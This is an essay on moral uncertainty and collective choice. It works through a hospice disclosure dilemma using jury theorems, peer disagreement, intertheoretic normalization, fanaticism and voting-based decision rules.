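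They argue that the first kind of mistake is usually the greater risk when reasonable people object. If a reasonable person thinks a law is wrong, there is a significant chance that it is. Public reason liberals may also be right that imposing a law on people who reasonably reject it is disrespectful or damages trust. No plausible theory treats public justification as bad in itself. Many plausible theories include a presumption against coercion, and none includes a presumption in favour of it.

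Barrett and Schmidt doubt that these points are enough on their own, and add that public justification should be a low bar. A law passes if every reasonable person thinks it better than no law, even if nobody thinks it ideal. Few laws then fail, and some reasonable person considers each of those terrible. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with two reasonable people's assessments of three possible laws.

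| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Disastrous | OK | Great | Disastrous |
| Person 2 | Disastrous | OK | Disastrous | Great |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none, and both people would consider that a disaster. With a weaker requirement, it can enforce Law 1. An undecided legislator with a credence of about 0.5 in each person's view would probably choose Law 1 too, as a hedge, like option B at the hospice.

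Law 1 is both the compromise and the hedge here, partly because the legislator gives the two views equal credence. Suppose "great" is worth 10, "OK" 7 and "disastrous" 0. Once her credence in person 1's view passes 0.7, Law 2 has the higher expected score. But person 2 still thinks Law 2 would be disastrous, so Law 1 is still the only law both people can accept. An argument that convinces the legislator of person 1's view changes which law is the better hedge for her, but it doesn't make Law 2 any easier to justify to person 2.

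Barrett and Schmidt do not think the principle should always take precedence. Their main counterexample is a tax on meat. Some reasonable people believe that animals have no moral status and would reject the tax as intolerable moralizing. But farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even someone with a credence of 0.05 that factory farming is wrong should, in their view, regard it as disastrous in expectation. Lowering the bar further doesn't help, because a sufficiently strict law would still fail to clear it for people who think animals don't matter, and could still prevent an enormous amount of suffering. Laws that protect future generations or people abroad raise the same problem.

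Barrett and Schmidt respond to this problem by weakening the principle. In their version, a government has a strong reason not to enforce a law that reasonable people reject, and the reason is stronger if more of them reject the law or if they think it worse. Very high stakes can still override that reason. Barrett and Schmidt decline to classify everyone who denies that animals matter as unreasonable, because such views are serious positions in academic debate and common outside it. They also decline to require that reasonable people be uncertain and take high stakes into account even when they think a view improbable, because this would shrink the "public" to a small minority, mostly academic philosophers.

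The conclusion is sensible, but the argument for it mixes the two kinds of weight. The first consideration treats objections as evidence, so it would no longer apply if the government could be certain that the objectors were wrong. The consideration about respect would still apply, because people can have a claim to a justification even when they are mistaken. Animals and future people cannot object, so their protection depends on someone else's credence that their interests count.

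### From a head count to a credence

Someone who treats a society as though it had credences may take the shortcut of using the share of people who hold a view as the probability that it is correct. Some AI papers do this with survey results. The hospice director might likewise set her credence in view 1 at 0.6 because sixty of her hundred staff hold it.

The mathematics of voting does not support this. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members' chances are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each member is right 55% of the time, a majority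 of three is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. The votes are like tosses of a coin that slightly favours heads, which could easily land mostly tails in a few tosses but hardly ever in a thousand.

The director has a different question. She already knows how the staff voted and wants to know how likely view 1 is to be correct. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004), the answer depends on three numbers. These are her credence before the vote (*r*), each voter's reliability (*p*) and the majority's lead in votes (*m*). Her credence after the vote should be

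*rpᵐ* / (*rpᵐ* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)ᵐ).

The lead matters because votes on opposite sides cancel out. Each vote for view 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. At the hospice, forty votes on each side cancel, which leaves a lead of twenty. If the director had no opinion beforehand and each of her staff is 55% reliable, the odds in favour of view 1 are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1, so her credence in it should be about 98% rather than 60%.

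With a credence of 0.98, option A scores 9.8, B about 8 and C 0.2, so she should choose A and have staff tell patients everything. If she had used the shortcut, she would have chosen B.

The calculation depends on the lead in votes, not the share. Ten staff split six to four would give the director a credence of about 60%, which matches the vote share only by coincidence. A thousand split 510 to 490 would give her 98%, because the lead is again twenty. A sixty to forty split among a hundred independent staff would justify a credence of 60% only if each were right just 50.5% of the time. The result also depends on her credence before the vote. If she had good reason to start with just 1% in view 1, the same lead of twenty should raise it to 36%.

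List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes to convict by 507 to 493. On Condorcet's assumptions, the larger jury's verdict deserves more trust, because a lead of 14 votes is stronger evidence than a lead of 12, though most people would trust the unanimous jury more. With an even prior and jurors who are 55% reliable, the credence in guilt should be about 94% after the larger jury's verdict and 92% after the smaller jury's.

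That result depends on knowing how reliable the jurors are. Romeijn and Atkinson drop this assumption in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They start by treating every possible level of competence as equally likely, then use the votes as evidence about it, and find that the size of the jury matters as well as the lead. For example, suppose the jurors are all equally reliable, and their reliability is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. The unanimous jury of 12 then justifies a credence of more than 99.9%, but the vote of 507 to 493 justifies only about 67%, because a thousand people who split almost evenly are probably not much more reliable than a coin toss. On the same assumption, the hospice's vote of sixty to forty still justifies about 98%, so the shortcut fails even when we don't know how reliable the staff are.

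### A hundred judges or five sources

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Voting in secret does not guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room.

Suppose the hospice has five senior nurses, each of whom trained twenty of the hundred staff, and everyone holds the view of the nurse who trained them. If three of the five favour truthfulness, the vote is sixty to forty. But the director has only five independent opinions, split three to two. With a lead of one, her credence in view 1 should be 55%, and option B is best again with a score of 7.55. The ballot papers would look the same if a hundred people had each thought the question through alone, so to tell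 the difference she would have to find out how the staff reached their opinions.

A shared bias can make a majority worthless as evidence even when nobody copies anybody. Professional training might make staff favour truthfulness whether or not view 1 is correct. Suppose 65% of people with this training would hold view 1 if it were correct, and 55% would hold it even if it were wrong. A vote of sixty to forty for view 1 falls halfway between these figures, so it should only move an undecided director's confidence in view 1 from 50% to 49%.

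Misleading evidence can do more damage. If something about the case leads each person to be right only 45% of the time, then by the same formula the majority is 98% likely to be wrong, and adding more people makes the error more likely. The jury theorists Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann conclude in the encyclopedia entry that larger groups can still be more reliable than small ones, but that even an enormous group cannot be more reliable than the evidence its members share. Discussion before the vote spreads the same arguments to everyone, which makes the votes less independent, but it usually improves each person's judgement.

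No one can check how reliable the hospice's staff are about ethics, so 98% is no better supported than 60% as an estimate of how likely view 1 is to be correct. The director cannot get a credence from a head count without assuming something about the staff's reliability and independence, and taking the shortcut leaves that assumption unstated.

She also has to know what question each person was answering. A nurse might vote for truthfulness because she thinks it morally right, or because she finds it stressful to keep secrets. Only the first is a judgement about which view is correct. The jury theorem requires a correct answer, though Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it does not require moral realism. If moral facts depend on something a society has already constructed, its members can still judge those facts well or badly. But if moral truth differs from one member of staff to the next,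 they are answering different questions, and their votes cannot be combined as evidence about any single question. The votes also don't show how sure each person is, which matters if many of the sixty are uncertain.

None of these problems affects the staff's right to a vote. The twenty people who believe what one senior nurse taught them may add nothing to the evidence, but each of them still has to carry out the rule.

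### How far to defer to someone who disagrees

So far, the director has started with no opinion of her own. Suppose instead that she has thought hard about disclosure and is confident of view 1, then learns that the medical director, whose judgement she respects as much as her own, is equally confident of view 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of two siblings who remember the family piano being in different rooms. Discovering such a disagreement can be a strong reason to think that one's own belief is false.

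Philosophers call people who are equally likely to be right about a question epistemic peers, and they disagree about how far peers should defer to one another. According to the equal weight view, the director should ask how reliable she would have thought each of them was before she considered the arguments about disclosure. If she would have thought them equally likely to be right in a disagreement, her confidence in view 1 should now fall to 50%.

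In the main argument for this view, two friends judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the official results. At first they think they are equally good judges. Suppose it is reasonable for one of them to remain 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After enough disagreements, she could conclude that she is the better judge simply by comparing their verdicts and assuming that her friend made most of the mistakes. This would be absurd, since she has learned nothing about who was right.

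On one rival view, people may give their own judgement some extra weight because it is theirs. On another, which Thomas Kelly defended in 2005, whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original judgement. Kelly could be right about what rationality requires, but his view is hard for the director to apply because she and her colleague each believe their own assessment is correct.

A common objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave people with no moral convictions, because thoughtful people disagree about nearly every contested question in ethics. For instance, many people think same-sex marriage is immoral, and a supporter of same-sex marriage who treated all of them as her peers would have to seriously doubt her own view.

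Defenders reply that she need not treat them as peers. In arithmetic, it is easy to judge a friend's ability without relying on the disputed sum, but moral questions are connected. If she thinks the medical director has also been wrong about sedation, feeding tubes and confidentiality, she can reasonably expect him to be wrong about disclosure too. This protects her convictions, but she will end up deferring mostly to people who already agree with her. If she and the medical director disagree about enough of ethics, she may also have no way to judge his reliability without relying on views he disputes. The reply is more convincing for deep political divisions than for colleagues who agree about almost everything else.

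MacAskill and colleagues try to avoid taking sides. They use two examples from David Christensen in which two diners get different totals for a restaurant bill. Diners who added it up quickly in their heads should each think it quite likely that they made a mistake, while diners who checked it carefully several times can each reasonably think it very unlikely that they did. MacAskill and colleagues think that difficult ethical questions resemble the quick sum, and that on almost every view about peer disagreement, people who disagree about them should then lose some confidence. The comparison is persuasive for a question like the hospice's, where it is easy to overlook a consideration, but it doesn't show how much confidence the director should lose.

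"Equal weight" in this debate means equal reliability. If the director discovers that the medical director was exhausted when he formed his opinion, she can give that opinion less weight as evidence, but his exhaustion doesn't justify taking away his vote.

### Five or six theologians

Catholic theologians had an elaborate theory of deference long before the modern debate. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at the University of Salamanca, wrote that a person may lawfully follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable, a doctrine known as probabilism.

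An opinion was "probable", in the sense used then, if it could win the agreement of many prudent people, either through the arguments for it or through the authority of those who held it. Theologians disagreed about how many authorities this took, but on the prevailing account five or six learned and prudent ones were normally enough if they had reached the opinion independently. Those who only repeated others did not count, for much the same reason that the director should not count the nurses' trainees separately. A single theologian could be enough if he was as eminent as Alphonsus Liguori.

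Unlike jurors' votes, though, the authorities probabilists relied on could give a doubter permission to act without making it likely that the act was right. If six theologians permitted an act and sixty forbade it, Condorcet's reasoning would imply that the act was almost certainly wrong, assuming the theologians were independent and equally reliable. A probabilist could still allow it if the six had solid grounds. One defence was that a law binds people only once the lawgiver has made it sufficiently known, and a law in serious doubt has not been made sufficiently known.

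Blaise Pascal attacked the doctrine in his *Provincial Letters* as an invitation to moral laxity. In 1656 the Dominicans, Medina's own order, urged their members to adopt a stricter rule, which let a person follow the more permissive opinion only if it was more probable. Liguori changed his mind more than once and in about 1762 settled on a middle position, which allowed people to follow the permissive opinion if the two opinions were equally or almost equally probable, at least when the doubt was about whether a law existed.

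Even probabilists did not let people settle every doubt in this way. The rule applied to doubts about whether an act was lawful, but not when someone else had an established right. A man who knew he had owed money, but was unsure whether he had repaid it, could not simply adopt the convenient opinion. On the prevailing view, he had to pay his creditor at least a share of the debt, in proportion to the doubt.

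## Putting different views on a common scale

The hospice calculations so far have treated a point on view 1 as equal to a point on view 2, but nothing in the views supports this. Suppose someone rewrites view 2's scores as 0, 70 and 100. On view 2, C is still the best option, A is still the worst and B is still seven-tenths of the way from A to C, so the new numbers describe the same moral view. But the weighted scores become 6 for A, 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 70 = 32.8 for B and 40 for C. C now has the highest score, so the director should follow the family, even though she has not changed her mind about anything.

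### Why the unit is arbitrary

Scores like these usually get their meaning from gambles. If view 2 rates B as good as a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A, then B's score belongs seven-tenths of the way from A's to C's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent any sufficiently consistent ranking of options and gambles, along with the relative sizes of the gaps between options. But many sets of numbers do this equally well, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking they represent.

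Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit, but a physicist can work out the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same bath and comparing their readings. There is no obvious way to make a similar comparison between moral views.

Adding a constant to every score on one view doesn't change the ranking. If every score on view 2 rises by 100, every option's weighted score rises by 40. Multiplying the scores on one view can change the ranking. If a point on view 2 is worth *k* points on view 1, then A scores 6, B scores 4.8 + 2.8*k* and C scores 4*k*. B comes out best as long as *k* is between about 0.43 and 4. So the director needs some reason to think that *k* falls in that range, but she doesn't need its exact value.

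Economists encountered this problem first, when comparing different people's preferences. They represent a person's preferences with a number called "utility", whose unit is also arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. The claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him is an interpersonal comparison, and their utility functions alone give it no meaning. The director needs an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim about how much is at stake according to one moral view relative to another.

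### Four ways to equalize

One solution is to rescale each set of scores until some statistical property is the same for all of them. Lockhart proposed equalizing the range, the gap between the best and worst options. Economists call this the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three methods that use all the options. The first equalizes the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The second equalizes the average distance from the median option, and the third equalizes the average difference between any two options. The four quantities for the hospice's original scores are as follows.

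| | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 4.32 | 4.19 |
| Average distance from the median option | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Average difference between two options | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Three of the methods leave the original scores unchanged. To equalize the variance, the director divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, which gives weighted scores of about 1.39 for A, 1.78 for B and 0.95 for C. All four methods therefore favour B. They also favour B if view 2's scores are 0, 70 and 100, because each method's rescaling cancels the tenfold increase.

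The methods can give different results when there are more options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying. If the two ranges are set equal, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. The range depends only on the extremes, but the absolutist view puts almost every option near the top or the bottom, while the utilitarian view puts most options near the middle. The other three methods account for this difference in spread and give the absolutist view less influence.

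### Equal say

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that equalizing the range is arbitrary, since one could instead equalize the gap between the average option and the worst, or between the best and the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer with a principle of equal say: theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. This rules out both alternatives, because they would give a theory and the theory that exactly reverses its values different amounts of influence.

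They make the principle precise in two ways. The first starts from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision. A theory's say could therefore be measured by its distance from indifference. View 1's scores can be treated as the point (10, 8, 0) in space, and the nearest point with three equal scores is (6, 6, 6). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between them is √(4² + 2² + 6²), or about 7.5. For view 2 it is about 7.3. This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal variance have equal say. Defining distance as the sum of the three differences instead leads to the method based on the median, and defining it as the largest difference leads to equal range.

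The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. If equal say means that a little extra credence is equally likely to change the decision whichever theory receives it, the right method uses the average difference between options. But winning a decision about a pinprick matters much less to a utilitarian than winning one about a million lives. If the measure also includes how much the change improves the decision by the theory's own standard, the right method is equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural, and they tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments support.

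The arguments are good ones for anybody who already wants equal say, but they don't show that anybody should.

### One decision at a time

Suppose a court forbids option C. On the original scores, B still beats A by 7.6 to 6. But if the director rescales using only the two remaining options, the better option on each view gets 1 and the worse gets 0, whichever method she uses. A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. View 1's slight preference for A now counts as much as view 2's strong preference for B, and the director switches from B to A because she lost an option she wasn't going to take.

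When she is uncertain among three views, rescaling them for each decision can lead her to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with an example like the following.

| | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Option Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, rescaling reduces the problem to comparing the total credence on each side. Someone choosing between X and Y should choose Y, by 0.7 to 0.3. She should also choose Z over Y by 0.7 to 0.3, but X over Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

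For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would set the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face. The same choice can then have low stakes on one view and high stakes on another. A small lie, for example, might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Hardly anyone could do the calculation, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making it. MacAskill and colleagues, whose book shares two authors with the paper, tentatively favor rescaling for each decision. They argue that if two theories are incomparable, this cannot misrepresent the stakes, because there is no fact about which theory has more at stake. The hospice's trustees could compromise by setting one scale for all the policies they expect to consider that year, which would at least prevent circles among those policies.

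The variance also depends on how someone lists the options. If the hospice splits C into "follow the spouse" and "follow the children", and both versions score the same as C did, view 2's influence grows by about 8% relative to view 1's. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving every option a size, so that the two versions of C divide C's original size between them. Somebody still has to choose the sizes, and a committee member who drafts the agenda might rig them, whereas a director working alone has no reason to.

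### What people share

The arithmetic is the same for people and theories, but there is much more evidence about people, because the only evidence about a theory is its content. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, they are probably suffering about equally. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), suggests that our shared biology may make such comparisons between people possible, and doubts that anything similar could support comparisons between theories. People can also describe what they feel, though some exaggerate, and show what they would give up to get their way.

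This evidence is about how much something matters to a person, but the hospice's scores measure how wrong the staff think each option is. When the forty say that A is ten points worse than C, they mean that it does a serious wrong to patients and families, not that it would upset the staff. A calm nurse and an anxious one could agree on how serious the wrong is and still be upset by it to very different degrees. So if the trustees average these scores, they face the intertheoretic problem too. They could instead ask how much each person would mind being overruled. Biology and testimony could help to answer that, but the answer would not show how wrong any of the options is.

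MacAskill and colleagues try to compare moral theories by comparing the people who hold them. It makes sense to say that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination. If both want to avoid wrongdoing in proportion to how bad they believe it is, we can compare their moral views by comparing the strength of their desires. But Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that some people are much more conscientious than others, so Jane may simply care more about morality than James does.

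### The sceptics

MacAskill and colleagues list several philosophers who deny that intertheoretic comparisons are possible. James Hudson and Edward Gracely think they are never possible, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. Broome's example is a change in population, which different theories value in their own units. He thinks these units usually have no common measure.

Hedden shows how hard it is to find a common scale even for two closely related theories. Totalism ranks outcomes by total happiness and averagism by average happiness. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which is now *x*. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times *x*, and average happiness would fall by half of *x*. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, an uncertain agent should support the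 policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in averagism. Multiplying the averagist scores by a large number would change the population at which totalism outweighs averagism, but there seems to be no good reason to choose any particular number.

Sepielli once proposed using cases on which the theories agree. Totalists and averagists agree about worlds that contain only one person, so those worlds could have the same scores on both theories. But they also agree about how worlds with two equally happy people compare. If one person with a happiness of 10 scores 10 on both theories, two such people score 20 on totalism and 10 on averagism. Matching the scores for two-person worlds would therefore give a different conversion between the theories than matching them for one-person worlds. The hospice director might look for a common point in the same way, perhaps a careless drug error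 that is wrong on both views, but she should check whether several cases give similar answers.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. For example, two forms of utilitarianism might agree about humans, but only one also counts animals. Saving a human life seems to matter equally on both. The sceptics' argument about units would rule out all comparisons, including this one, so it proves too much. Christian Tarsney similarly argues that precise comparisons are often possible between theories that share some principles.

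This reply is also a reason to doubt that equal range or equal variance correctly describes how theories compare. Suppose 100 humans have a total value of 100 both under utilitarianism that counts only humans and under utilitarianism that also counts animals, and adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 under the second theory. Equalizing the ranges scales that 500 down to 100, which reduces the value of the humans to 20. Anyone who started to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought.

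The reply is convincing for theories that differ on one point, but views 1 and 2 differ about what the hospice owes people in the first place.

### Building the scale from choices

Constructivists hold that people create intertheoretic comparisons through their judgements about how to act when uncertain, and do not have to discover them inside the theories. In Jacob Ross's example, a diner chooses between veal and a vegetarian wrap. Saying that a hundred times as much is at stake on Peter Singer's view of animals as on the traditional one partly means that the diner should order the wrap once her credence in Singer's view passes about 1%. Stefan Riedener later proved that if someone's judgements about such cases are consistent enough, there is a common scale that fits them all.

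The director could try this by asking how confident in view 1 she would have to be for A and C to seem equally sensible. If the answer is 50%, the gap between A and C is the same size on both views, as in the original table. If it is 91%, the gap is about ten times larger on view 2, and she should choose C.

Hedden objects that this is circular. The director wanted to use a theory to work out what to do when she is uncertain, but she must first supply judgements about what to do when she is uncertain. He compares the method to a theorem by Harsanyi, which shows how to scale people's utilities once we know how society should rank the outcomes, even though that ranking is what we wanted to find out. He also says he has almost no intuitions about such cases. The objection is fair, but the method can still help someone who has these intuitions, because one judgement about A and C fixes the conversion,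 which then gives an answer about B at every level of credence.

Makins proposes a more personal scale. The director asks how much she would want each option if view 1 were true, and then if view 2 were true. Her answers all measure the strength of her own desires, so they share a unit. The method also works for views that give no scores, such as the Ten Commandments. But her desires include self-interested ones. If following view 2 would make her job harder, she might want the options it recommends less, even supposing it is true. Makins accepts this because he is asking what it is rational for a person to do given everything she cares about. The trustees might object, since they hired her to make decisions for a hospice.

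Both proposals require a single mind. Each member of the staff could build a scale this way, but somebody would then have to compare the hundred scales.

### To whom is equal say fair?

Lockhart defended equal range as fair to competing theories and compared it to giving every voter an equal vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a decision matters little according to some theory, the agent should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They defend equal say mainly as a way to decide when there is no fact about how the theories compare, or when the true comparison would let an improbable theory dominate the decision.

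That defence does not depend on fairness. If the director knows nothing about whether more is at stake on view 1 or view 2, treating them equally is a reasonable default, but she should abandon it as soon as she finds a reason to think the stakes differ. The staff, by contrast, can insist on equal votes even if everyone knows that the forty care more.

Equal say is a fair way to share power among people, but it often distributes help unfairly. Suppose the hospice must choose between relieving one patient's severe pain and moving another patient away from a noisy lift. If it rescales their preferences to have equal variance, it discards the most important fact about them, that one of them is in agony.

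### Fanaticism

Even with a credence of 0.001, the absurd third view can determine the choice if its stakes are large enough. Suppose that, on this view, telling a dying patient the prognosis is a kind of killing, so that A and B score −10,000 and C scores 0. This subtracts 10 points from both A and B. A falls to about −4 and B to about −2.4, while C stays at about 4, so the director should follow the family because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false.

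Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a more extreme example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is almost sure that utilitarianism is true, but has a tiny credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. However small that credence is, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. Ross suggested that Doug could either accept the conclusion or have no more than an infinitesimal credence in such views. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. A credence of zero would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help either, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Infinities then appear on both sides, so the rule gives no answer.

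They point out that uncertainty about ordinary facts raises the same problem, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to cover both. They also suggest that Doug's scale may be wrong. He assumed that saving a life matters equally on both theories. If lying matters equally on both instead, then saving lives matters infinitely less on the absolutist view, and he should lie. If he divides his credence between the two scales, even a very small credence in the second makes lying the better choice.

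Finite stakes are harder to deal with. Makins observes that being sensitive to stakes and being swamped by them are the same property. A driver who wears a seat belt lets an unlikely outcome guide her, as does a legislator who taxes meat in case factory farming is wrong. Equalizing the variance would limit the influence of the third view at the hospice, but also that of an unlikely view that was correct about the stakes being enormous. Nobody has found a principled way to decide how much influence high stakes should give an unlikely view.

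Fanaticism means something different in a group. Suppose one of the hundred staff is sure of the third view and the trustees average everybody's scores. Her scores lower the averages for A and B by about 100 points each, and the hospice follows the family whatever the other ninety-nine think. She has no doubt about her view, so she isn't gambling on an improbable one. The problem is that one person controls the decision, and her colleagues can complain that their votes have no effect. The trustees can therefore limit her influence without deciding whether her view is plausible.

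The trustees should be more careful if the large number describes a need. A patient who would be terrified by hearing her prognosis may really have a stake in the rule a hundred times larger than a nurse's, and the trustees can find out by talking to her. She is unlike Nozick's imagined "utility monster", which gains so much from everything that a utilitarian would have to give it all the resources, an outcome many people think would be unfair to everyone else.

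## Choosing a decision rule

Even after the director has settled her weights and put the two views on one scale, she still needs a rule for choosing an option, and so do the hundred staff. Most rules that philosophers propose for an uncertain agent have a counterpart for groups that picks the same option, but an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

### The favourite or the average

Under My Favorite Theory, an uncertain agent should follow the view she finds most likely. For the director this is view 1, so she should choose A. The staff would also choose A under plurality rule, where the option with the most first-choice votes wins. The vote would be 60 to 40.

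Both rules are easy to apply, and neither needs a common scale. But the verdict of My Favorite Theory depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism. If her utilitarianism divides into ten equally plausible varieties, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes her favourite at 10%. The same thing happens if the director divides her 0.6 in view 1 equally between two versions, one about respect for patients and one about trust in the hospice. Each version gets 0.3, so view 2 becomes her favourite at 0.4, and under the rule she should follow the family.

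Plurality rule doesn't have this flaw, because sixty people can all vote for A even if their reasons differ. Its strict counterpart is My Favorite Option, under which an agent chooses the option most likely to be best. Both rules go wrong when similar options split the support. Suppose A comes in two versions, telling patients on admission and waiting a week. If thirty of the sixty prefer each version, C wins with forty votes.

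These rules all ignore everything below first place. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an agent with credence 0.51 in a theory that scores three options at 10, 9 and −10, and credence 0.49 in a theory that scores them at −10, 9 and 10. Both favourite rules pick the first option, which has a 49% chance of being terrible, over the second, which is certain to be nearly the best. A group may have good reason to ignore strength of opinion, since one vote each is simple and gives nobody extra power for feeling strongly. But the director isn't sharing power with anyone, so ignoring how bad A might be would only discard information she has.

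Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the averaging rule in the earlier calculations, uses that information and picks B. The counterpart for groups is weighted utilitarianism, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results. If we treat the staff's scores as utilities and give everyone the same weight, this rule also picks B.

Makins sets out a common argument for the average. People use the same decision theory for the weather, elections and financial markets, so they should also use it for morality unless there is a special reason not to. Kaczmarek and colleagues think there may be such a reason, because rival moral theories may have no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. Their reply is weaker against someone who has already found a common unit.

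The best-known argument for using a weighted sum for groups is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which Diamond challenged with his coin toss. Under Harsanyi's assumptions about risk and indifference, society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, all the weights must be positive. The mathematics is the same if moral theories replace the individuals and the director replaces society, so the theorem also gives her a reason to use a weighted sum.

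The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't imply that a theory's weight should depend on the director's credence in it, or that each member of staff should have the same weight. In the hospice, B has the highest weighted sum as long as view 1's weight is between 3/8 and 7/2 times view 2's.

Newberry and Ord object that averaging is bad at finding compromises. Suppose B scored only 4 on each view. With credence *p* in view 1, A averages 10*p* and C averages 10(1 − *p*). One of these is always at least 5, so B never wins. They think an option that is tolerable on every view can be better than one that is barely conscionable on some view. This is easy to accept for a group, because A or C would leave some of the staff with a rule they can hardly bear. If the director chooses A and view 2 is true, she does something seriously wrong, but the score of 0 already reflects how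 wrong it is. She would need a separate argument for being cautious about moral risk, and that argument cannot rest on the unfairness of leaving someone with nothing.

### When views only rank the options

Averaging is impossible if a view ranks the options without scoring them, as Kant's ethics arguably does. MacAskill proposed treating the choice as a voting problem, with theories as the voters. Social choice theorists had already worked out which rules suit which kinds of information, so philosophers could borrow their results.

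MacAskill and colleagues concede two differences between moral uncertainty and social choice. The first is that theories do not all count equally, which they can handle by weighting each theory's vote by the agent's credence in it. The second, which they regard as more important, is that social choice theorists usually assume every individual supplies the same kind of information. An uncertain agent may have one theory that gives comparable scores, another whose scores she cannot compare with those of any other theory, and a third that gives only a ranking.

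Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, argues that theories vary even more than this. Some only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, some allow infinite values, and common-sense morality is precise about some comparisons and vague about others. An agent could add structure to the simpler theories, strip it from the richer ones, or combine theories in several stages. Tarsney finds serious drawbacks in all three and tentatively defends the last as the least bad. The hospice's trustees have an easier job because they can give every person the same ballot. They may lose information if they ask only for rankings, but they can choose what to ask, whereas the director can't get a score from a theory that doesn't contain one.

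MacAskill and colleagues argue against the favourite rules even when moral views only rank the options, using a case they call Judge. Julia is a judge who is very confident that Smith is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, and a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three views.

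| Credence | View | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Utilitarian | A (convict), B (retrial), C (acquit) |
| 34% | Common-sense | B, C, A |
| 31% | Deontological | C, B, A |

Under both favourite rules, Julia should convict an innocent man, although she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. The retrial is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other in pairwise votes. It beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. The retrial also wins under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it and weights the points by credence. It scores 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction. A panel of a hundred judges divided in the same proportions would get the same results.

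The next case, Hiring Decision, has no Condorcet winner. Jason must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers of work. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist view that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. Weighted by Jason's credence, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so each applicant loses to one of the others.

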